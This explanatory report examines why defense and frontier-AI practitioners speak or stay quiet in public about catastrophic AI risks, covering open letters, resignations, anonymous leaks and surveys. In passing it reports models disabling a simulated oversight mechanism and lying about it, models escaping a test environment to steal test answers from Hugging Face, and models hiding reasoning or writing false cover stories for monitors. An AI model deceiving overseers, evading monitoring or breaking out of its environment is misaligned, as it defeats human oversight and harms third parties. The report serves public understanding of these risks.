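# Why practitioners in defense and AI firms avoid discussing catastrophic risks in public

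## What do practitioners know that the public does not?

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, plan operations and pick targets, and some of the software comes from the companies behind popular chatbots. The people who build and test these systems see failures, trial results and contract terms that outsiders do not. People often complain that these practitioners avoid talking in public about the worst that could happen. To judge whether this is true, and why it might be, it helps to know who they are, which dangers they would be discussing and what kind of statement they would be making. The kind of statement matters because an engineer who is free to voice a worry could still go to prison for revealing the test result behind it.

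### Who the practitioners are

A practitioner here means someone who works, or recently worked, on AI or autonomous systems in a military, a defense contractor or an AI company. Some are service members who test or operate the equipment. Others are civilian officials, such as the staff of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the unit's plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other data and find connections that human analysts miss. Practitioners also include engineers at contractors such as Northrop Grumman, which in 2024 was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks.

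The newest group works at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". In May 2026, the War Department announced agreements that extended such work to classified networks and to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). One of the two network levels involved holds information classified up to "secret" (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) attributes Anthropic's absence to a dispute over safety restrictions on military use.

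Anthropic's staff are still practitioners. An April 2026 policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cites newspaper reports that the military used the company's model Claude in its war against Iran, as part of a targeting and intelligence system called Maven. A researcher who joined an AI company to improve a chatbot may therefore have worked on part of a weapons process, perhaps without ever meeting a soldier.

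The term "practitioner" has to exclude ordinary users of AI. The War Department says more than 1.3 million people have used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and most of them presumably know no more about the dangers of the models than other office workers who use chatbots.

### Which catastrophes

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, unintended war or lasting loss of human control. Scholars set different thresholds for it. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) requires at least one million deaths, across several regions of the world, within a span of minutes to several years. An earlier definition discussed in the paper excludes a disaster that kills 10,000 people and includes one that kills 10 million.

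**An autonomous weapon starts or widens a war.** Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, imagine an armed system patrolling a tense border. Soldiers on the other side fire warning shots, which the system mistakes for an attack. It fires back, or recommends that its commanders do so, and the two countries may end up in a fight that neither government chose. This is the clearest case of autonomy risk, the danger that arises because a system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one.

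Weapons with some autonomy are decades old. The Patriot air defense system and the Navy's Aegis can both, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human firing each shot. As ARI explains, those systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why one fired. Newer systems learn their rules from examples and can fail without warning on inputs that differ from those examples. A model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Russia and could assign high confidence to its wrong answers. ARI finds the risk of unintended escalation highest when a weapon has lost its link to human controllers, which is also when commanders have the most reason to want it autonomous.

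Maas and colleagues thought such a weapon would not kill a million people by itself, at least in the near term, given what the weapons cost and how many industry could make. On that view, the catastrophe would come from the war that follows. They saw much more potential for global catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons.

**AI misleads people in nuclear warning or command.** Suppose a faulty sensor reports a missile, software labels the signal a probable attack, and a president has minutes to decide whether to believe it. Technical failures have already caused several nuclear false alarms, Agahi notes, and better software might prevent some of them by comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with known missiles, or by recognizing that the sensor is broken. But the same software may lack the political context that a human officer uses to judge whether an attack makes sense.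 AI outside the nuclear system can also do harm. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that AI in conventional forces can shorten the time for decisions, and that a recommendation whose reasoning no one can inspect can push a leader toward acting.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although AI is entering the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. They also note that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. However, states have no consensus on what human control means in practice, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.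 The public could learn more about that from someone who knows which screens an officer sees, and how long the officer has to look at them, than from the diplomatic text.

**A general-purpose model escapes human control.** A company might give an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) access to its cloud computers for a long job. The agent could then pursue a goal nobody intended, hide this from the software monitoring it, and copy itself to outside machines, so that the company could no longer shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

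Researchers have produced parts of this in the laboratory. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts still disagree widely about the risk. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the problem in time.

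Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies and called loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, though it is easy to misread as "unlikely". The evidence comes from systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Uuk and colleagues found weak external validity in every study, meaning that none gave strong grounds for thinking that a model would behave in real use as it did in the test. Much of the evidence on real use is in AI companies' own records, which their staff can read but most outside researchers cannot.

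### Opinion, fact and criticism

"Speaking out" covers at least three acts, each with different obstacles. A hypothetical example is an engineer who tests missile-warning software for a contractor.

| Kind of statement | What the engineer might say | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A general opinion about danger | "Software like this should stay away from launch decisions." | The reaction of managers and colleagues; for people with access to secrets, sometimes a duty to submit the text first |
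| A specific non-public fact | "In the spring trial it took a satellite launch for an attack." | Secrecy law or a confidentiality agreement |
| Criticism of the employer | "My company should never have bid for this contract." | A non-disparagement agreement, or fear for the job and the shares that come with it |

The opinion reveals nothing confidential and is the easiest of the three to publish. Serving personnel do publish such opinions. Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, signed the paper with the border example, which carried a note that the views were not those of the Army or the government. Prepublication review, which requires people with access to secrets to submit their writing to the government before publishing it, can delay or weaken an opinion. Most company staff face no comparable rule for a bare opinion. If anything holds them back, it is more likely to be the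 people around them or that they are not worried.

The engineer may not be free to disclose the trial result. If the government has classified it, meaning formally restricted it because its release could harm national security, disclosure can be a crime. If it belongs to a company, the engineer has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, a contract not to reveal the employer's non-public information. Facts of this kind tend to reach the public late. Biddle's articles rest on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. His outlet, The Intercept, obtained them more than a year after the companies signed, and only by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. One of the articles, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal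 rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. Officials and company staff who had worked on the contract could have told the public this earlier if they had been free to.

On February 28, 2026, during the Iran war, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike in discussing what happens when a military relies on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. Only insiders know how much the software contributed and whether an analyst had a realistic chance to catch the error. ARI considered it unclear whether analysts in the campaign could assess and stop the AI's recommendations, and a group of US senators had to write to the Secretary of War for answers.

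Employees can criticize their employer without revealing a secret. An OpenAI employee could read Biddle's article and say in public that the company should have turned the work down, without breaching confidentiality. A non-disparagement agreement would still forbid this, because it is a contract not to criticize an employer, even with public facts. Money can discourage criticism even without such an agreement. AI companies pay partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them on a schedule, and people who expect to lose unvested shares if they are fired have a reason to be careful. Dismissal, demotion, loss of a security clearance or any other punishment for raising a concern is called retaliation.

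Listeners take an insider's opinion seriously because they suppose it rests on non-public facts, but the insider cannot show them those facts. They therefore cannot tell a warning based on a failed test from one based on a magazine article, and they have the same difficulty judging reassurances.

### Secrecy, silence and voice

Secrecy and silence are different, though everyday speech treats them as the same. Secrecy is a rule against speaking, which an engineer cannot break without violating the law or a contract. Silence is a choice not to speak when one could. If an engineer would speak once the rule was lifted, secrecy was the obstacle. Otherwise, changing the law will do little.

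The line between secrecy and silence is not always clear. In *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey distinguish formal secrecy, which rests on law and regulation, from informal secrecy, which rests on networks and trust. They add a third form, "public or open secrecy", where people know something but don't discuss it. Their introduction follows the philosopher Sissela Bok in treating secrecy as intentional concealment. By that standard, if everyone in a laboratory has noticed a problem and nobody mentions it, the problem is a secret only if someone means to hide it. This report uses "secrecy" more narrowly and counts the case as silence, because no rule forbids discussing the problem.

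Formal secrecy often has a good reason. ARI expects opponents to feed military AI false data and misleading inputs, and knowing exactly when a warning system fails would help them deceive it. Citizens would want to know the engineer's trial result, but an adversary could use it. Much of what AI companies withhold is harder to justify. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, including safety practices and pre-release testing. Some of that information could help an attacker, but a good deal of it might only embarrass the company, and outsiders are poorly placed to say how much. Governments also withhold safety information. In August 2026, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working out secret safety measures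 together.

Some people who are quiet in public speak up at work. Management researchers use "voice" to mean raising a concern or suggestion with someone able to act on it. *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), a review by the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison, describes silence as withholding such input from people higher up. Organizational silence occurs when many members of an organization withhold concerns they could raise. In a later review, Morrison (2022) deliberately excludes external whistleblowing from the definition of voice. Most research on why employees stay quiet is therefore about what they tell their superiors, and applying it to what they tell newspapers or parliaments requires care.

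Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, either inside the organization or outside it. In a US government department, that person may be an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints with some independence from the department's leaders. A report counts as a protected disclosure, for which the law forbids punishment, only if its content, sender and recipient all qualify. An engineer who reports a failed trial to an inspector general has spoken up, perhaps at some personal risk, but the public may never hear of it and so cannot tell that engineer from a colleague who saw the same result and thought no more about it.

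## How much do they say in public, and about what?

In 2026, hundreds of people at AI companies warned publicly, under their own names, that AI could escape human control, and a few of them talked about human extinction. So it is wrong to say that practitioners at AI companies avoid the subject altogether. That claim is closer to the truth for specific facts, such as what a model did in an internal test, which staff have mostly given to reporters anonymously. It is harder to judge whether the armed forces and their traditional contractors avoid the subject, because the evidence covers what they think rather than what they say in public.

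### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from these companies. The number passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by early September.

The statement is about AI that does AI research. Companies already have their models write code and run experiments. If models start designing their own successors, each generation could build the next one faster than people can understand or control it. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so the tools would have to include a way to check that the others had slowed down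 too.

The signers' request was modest. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked no company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, and all other companies 18. The counts are a poor guide to how outspoken each company's staff are, because Google and Meta employ many people who never work on a frontier model.

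The signatories near the top of the list include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, which is unusual for an open letter from employees. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. OpenAI's staff were not defying their employer either. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a company statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said much the same on a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter therefore shows that staff will talk about catastrophe when their managers share the worry, but not what they do when their managers don't.

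Even with that much protection, 267 of the first-day signers, nearly one in four, withheld their names. The list doesn't include their reasons. Some may have feared their employer, and others may not have wanted strangers to find them.

The change since 2024 is easy to overstate. That year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter. They were complaining about their own companies' confidentiality agreements, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. It is much easier to sign a request to the government that the chief executive has also signed.

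In the terms used earlier, "Pacing the Frontier" is almost pure opinion. The 70 comments that signers attached to it are more varied, and some are lukewarm. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes from such comments that signing does not mean agreement. By contrast, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, with no known way to control them, "insane and suicidal".

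A few comments come close to criticism of an employer. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Jon Wolverton, also at Google, felt that competition pushed all the labs to minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Disclosures of new information are harder to find. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month, but Anthropic had already published research in June saying that Claude wrote most of the company's code.

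Several signers also gave a reason for signing that bears on public silence. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once people at labs in both China and the United States could see that the others also wanted to slow down. On this account, many people had held the opinion for some time without knowing how many of their colleagues and competitors shared it.

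### A resignation in September

Jacob Coxon, one of the 533 Anthropic signers, resigned on September 8 and explained why in a long post on X. In it he said that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and he thought neither company was acting responsibly. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, he accused OpenAI's staff of not grasping the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff did grasp them but were racing anyway because they believed any other winner would be less careful.

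Speaking out cost the Anthropic whistleblower his equity in the company. He told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, and that he left two months before then. Because he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic, he was more believable to people who suspect that talk of doom advertises a powerful product. He did keep shares in OpenAI.

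Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him in public. This is stronger evidence against a general silence than the resignation, because people who resign are freer to talk. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work (research on making models pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams and was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

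Most of what practitioners say in public is opinion, along with some unusually blunt criticism of employers. They reveal less new information. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he described as a daily fact of working with them. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared the race would lead it to do so. The interview would have given a regulator a serious warning but no particular test, document or decision to investigate.

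Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, the public record understates the alarm at the top of these companies, even when it is full of warnings. Marks's remark about senior staff is consistent with this. But both men were describing other people's beliefs, and people who are very worried about AI may spend their time with others who are too.

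The post had more than 115 million views within about a day. In February, after an earlier round of warnings, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) had found that the topic hardly registered in Congress. This time dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu pushed a bill to make developers build in a "kill switch", Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. The Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency, and the House had four working days left before the election.

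One senior Democrat, who would speak only anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker thought that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon and his colleagues had offered nothing that a skeptical member could check.

### What staff say without their names

Facts have also come out through company disclosures. A week before "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI reported that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. This is among the most specific public evidence of loss of control. But OpenAI had an incentive to go public, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, and had already gone to the police. It is unclear whether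 the public would have heard about a similar escape that harmed no outsider.

Staff also speak anonymously. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 24, 2026), Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but the most advanced models had sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the monitors. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and feared that the executives would choose profits over safety.

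This article contains everything in the named statements, plus facts they lack, but those facts are vague. The sources did not say which model wrote a cover story, in which test, or how often. "Many employees" could mean most of the safety staff or a worried minority, and some of the sources did not work for either company. Still, two dozen is a lot of sources for a story like this, and neither company disputes it in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might hold back even at a cost.

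The doubts were less of a secret than the article's headline suggests. In September, Hubinger had written on X that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Mills's sources could probably have said they were worried without anonymity. They more likely needed it to describe test results and complain about their executives, especially after news broke in early October that OpenAI had fired three employees. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, and the company says they mishandled sensitive information, as Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

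Staff at AI companies were already confiding in outsiders in 2024. A report for the State Department drew on interviews with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Several employees shared fears about lax safety or weak containment on the understanding that nobody would name them or their companies, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*.

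In *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes six people or groups who attached their names to a disclosure over a period of years, and 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders went to journalists anonymously. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is "far outpacing" named disclosure. That may be right, but AIWI picked these 22 cases from more than 70, so their ratio doesn't measure how common each kind is. The cases are also not all about catastrophic risk. The named group includes a Tesla employee and Frances Haugen, who disclosed documents about the harms of Facebook's products.

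The collection is more useful for showing what anonymous insiders talk about. They reported that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations for its main models from months to days, and that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A legislator could follow up on facts like these. The reports also come from different places than the open letters do. Five of the 16 cases concern xAI, whose staff account for at most 18 of the 1,134 first-day signatures on "Pacing the Frontier". Judging the industry by Anthropic, whose chief executive signs the letters, would make it look more open than it is.

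### Surveys of silence

A survey could, in principle, measure how many people stay quiet, which we can't learn from anecdotes about those who speak. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 82% of AI workers told Movchan Agency, a public relations firm, that they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once.

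This figure is very weak evidence of how much practitioners say in public about catastrophic risks. It measures whether people speak up inside their company, not in public, and it combines very different worries. An engineer who let an inflated accuracy figure pass in a sales presentation counts the same as one who kept quiet about a model that had tried to escape. A single occasion is enough to be counted, and people in most jobs could probably think of one. "AI workers" is also a far wider group than the staff of frontier AI companies. The figure therefore can't be read as the share of frontier researchers who are hiding fears of catastrophe.

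AIWI has surveyed insiders at frontier AI companies, and Nathan Labenz summarized the results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Most respondents did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and none were confident that regulators would understand a report and act on it. Unanimity like that usually points to a small sample, or to one made up of people who were already frustrated. The answers also describe what might keep someone from speaking up, but not how often it does.

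A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University for staff at six companies, may do better. Its questions cover the concerns people have, the barriers to raising them and the channels available. AIWI advises respondents to use a personal device on a private network, and they need not say where they work. This anonymity probably makes the answers franker, but it also makes it harder to know who gave them. People with a grievance also have more reason than others to spend 15 minutes on the questions.

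For a useful measure of how much practitioners speak up, researchers would first have to ask them whether they had ever had a serious concern, and then whom they told. Otherwise, the results wouldn't distinguish employees who are afraid to speak from those who have no concerns.

### Defense practitioners

"Pacing the Frontier" was a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, so colonels and missile engineers would not be expected among its signers. More than a thousand of the first-day signers worked for companies with Pentagon contracts (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), but the statement was about automated AI research. Coxon's post and Mills's article were mainly about models escaping human control. AI company staff have addressed military uses elsewhere, for example in the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", but their best-known warnings of 2026 deal with only one of the catastrophes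 described earlier. People who know how an early-warning system presents a suspected missile launch, or how an armed drone behaves when it loses its radio link, mostly work outside AI companies.

*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports the results of a seventy-question survey. Many of the respondents were serving in the US government. Most expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, within a few years, and superintelligence soon after. A representative of the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, said that it had found this group very difficult to reach in the past, so the 111 who answered may well be more interested in AI, or more willing to talk, than those who did not.

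The survey makes it hard to argue that national security officials have never thought about very powerful AI, but it covers their views, not whether they voice them in public. To compare the two sides properly, someone would have to count who signs open letters on autonomous weapons, by employer, and separate serving officers from retired ones, who no longer have a promotion to lose. It would also help to track how often officials speak at conferences as their departments tighten or relax the rules on attending. Even that would miss what officials tell legislators and allies in private. Defense practitioners probably say less in public than AI researchers do, because many of them need permission to publish, but neither the survey nor the AI companies' letters can establish this.

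| Kind of statement | AI companies | Defense organizations |
|---|---|---|
| General opinion about danger | Common in 2026, often under real names and with executives' support | Some serving people publish, with a note that the views are their own; how often is hard to judge |
| Specific non-public fact | Mostly from the company itself or from anonymous staff, often with too little detail to check | Often late, through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries |
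| Criticism of the employer | Some under real names, as with Coxon, Marks and Scholz; complaints about executives mostly anonymous | Hard to judge; the survey of 111 practitioners does not measure it |

Defense and AI practitioners differ most clearly in how openly they share opinions. Hubinger published a probability of human extinction while leading a safety team at the company he was talking about, and it is hard to imagine an officer in a nuclear command post doing the same. The two groups look much more alike in how openly they share facts. The public learned through a lawsuit that the Pentagon wanted AI that seldom refuses a request, and learned about the models' cover stories from people who would not give their names.

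## Are some quiet because they do not expect a catastrophe?

Practitioners who see no danger have nothing to warn about. If most of the quiet ones hold this view, whistleblower laws will change little, because nothing is stopping these people from speaking. Surveys give a rough idea of how many AI researchers think this way. There is less evidence on the armed forces, and most of it concerns whether officers trust AI. Older studies of nuclear weapons workers and NASA engineers help explain how people become comfortable with a danger they know well.

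### What AI researchers expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest figures, which are predictions a standing panel made in May and June 2026. Probably fewer than half of the panel's experts build AI for a living. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier report on the same panel, lists 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists and 57 industry professionals. The rest were economists and think-tank staff.

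*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports worries that researchers described in their own words. The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares those figures with chatbots' answers and shows how widely the researchers disagreed.

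| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Chance that each of 24 AI risks causes a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Average above 10% for 18 of the risks, if nobody takes new precautions |
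| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers, mid-2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts, in Kauk | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% |

Most of these people don't think a catastrophe is more likely than not, but many give it a high enough chance to be worth disclosing. Half of the researchers in 2023 put the chance of extinction or something like it at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Silence would be unsurprising only from people whose estimate was close to zero. At least one in twenty of the 2023 respondents answered 0%, though Kauk's figures don't show how many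 others answered close to 0%.

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion, even if it killed no one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030, and the median estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

Survey questions about extinction have their own problems. In the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, the typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or similar harm from AI in general, but 10% when the question specified a loss of control (Fortune, 2026). A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so many respondents were probably guessing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he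 thought the framing itself promoted the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The organizers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, and that every version had a median of 5% or 10%. This addresses small changes in wording, but if many skeptics refused to take part, as Dietterich did, the survey still overstates how worried the field is.

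The 3% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is weaker support for disbelief than it looks, because respondents gave only their top worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned or under control. Better evidence of calm is that 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. The respondents answered in June and July 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out. About three-quarters of them worked in universities or research organizations.

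O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much. But the company researchers included anyone in industry with a published paper, and most of them have probably never worked on a frontier model.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports anonymous interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Company staff said that their leaders encouraged such discussions, while academics felt they had to be careful. One PhD student said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought that academics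 feared for their funding. The sample is small and probably tilted toward people who take the idea seriously, since the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk. Even so, the interviews suggest that some of what looks like disbelief in universities is reluctance to look foolish.

Some practitioners may not expect a catastrophe because they know little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. They may never have encountered the arguments, or they may have heard enough to find them far-fetched and seen no reason to study them.

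### Officers, engineers and the word "catastrophe"

Studies of the armed forces tend to focus on trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an experiment from October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint design, in which each officer judged descriptions of AI systems that differed in several features at once, so that Lushenko could work out how much each feature mattered. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight features.

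In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that officers also questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, he cautions that his nearly 100 respondents were a convenience sample (people he could easily reach) and do not represent the US military.

The most useful finding for understanding silence is that officers may approve systems they don't trust (Lushenko, 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Someone who saw only the approval would assume the officer trusted the system.

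Civilian technologists are friendlier to military work than the protests at technology companies suggest. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) reported that nearly 40% felt neutral about such work and 38% felt positive. CSET later compared the results with a survey by the research organization RAND, which also found most technology workers willing. But people who are willing to work on a weapon may still believe it is dangerous, and some take such jobs because they think the weapon will be safer if they help build it.

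None of these studies asked officers or engineers how likely a catastrophe was, and many might find the question strange. An engineer working on the armed border system described earlier, which mistakes warning shots for an attack, might report that the tests had not covered warning shots, that the false-alarm rate was too high, or that the system's response broke the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may shoot. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the term "unintended engagements". Any of these phrases could describe the start of an accidental war, but the engineer's report would not contain the word "catastrophe".

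An engineer whose job was to test a sensor may not have thought about war. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would cause an AI accident or attack that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, the panel ranked autonomous or AI-assisted military systems just behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks.

### How people get used to danger

Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, observed this kind of language among American nuclear strategists. She attended their summer workshop in 1984, spent the following year at their university center, and described the experience in "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987). The strategists called dead civilians "collateral damage". Once Cohn had learned to talk like them, she found her own concerns hard to express. The vocabulary was about what happens to weapons, and its closest term to "peace"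 was "strategic stability". When she went back to ordinary English, the strategists treated her as ignorant. She was also less afraid when she spoke their language.

Cohn was one observer in one community, and she did not measure what the strategists privately believed. Her account fits defense engineering better than AI companies, where employees commonly discuss their "p(doom)", or estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. It also suggests that suppressed belief can be hard to distinguish from disbelief, because a person who never finds a professional way to express a fear may gradually stop having it.

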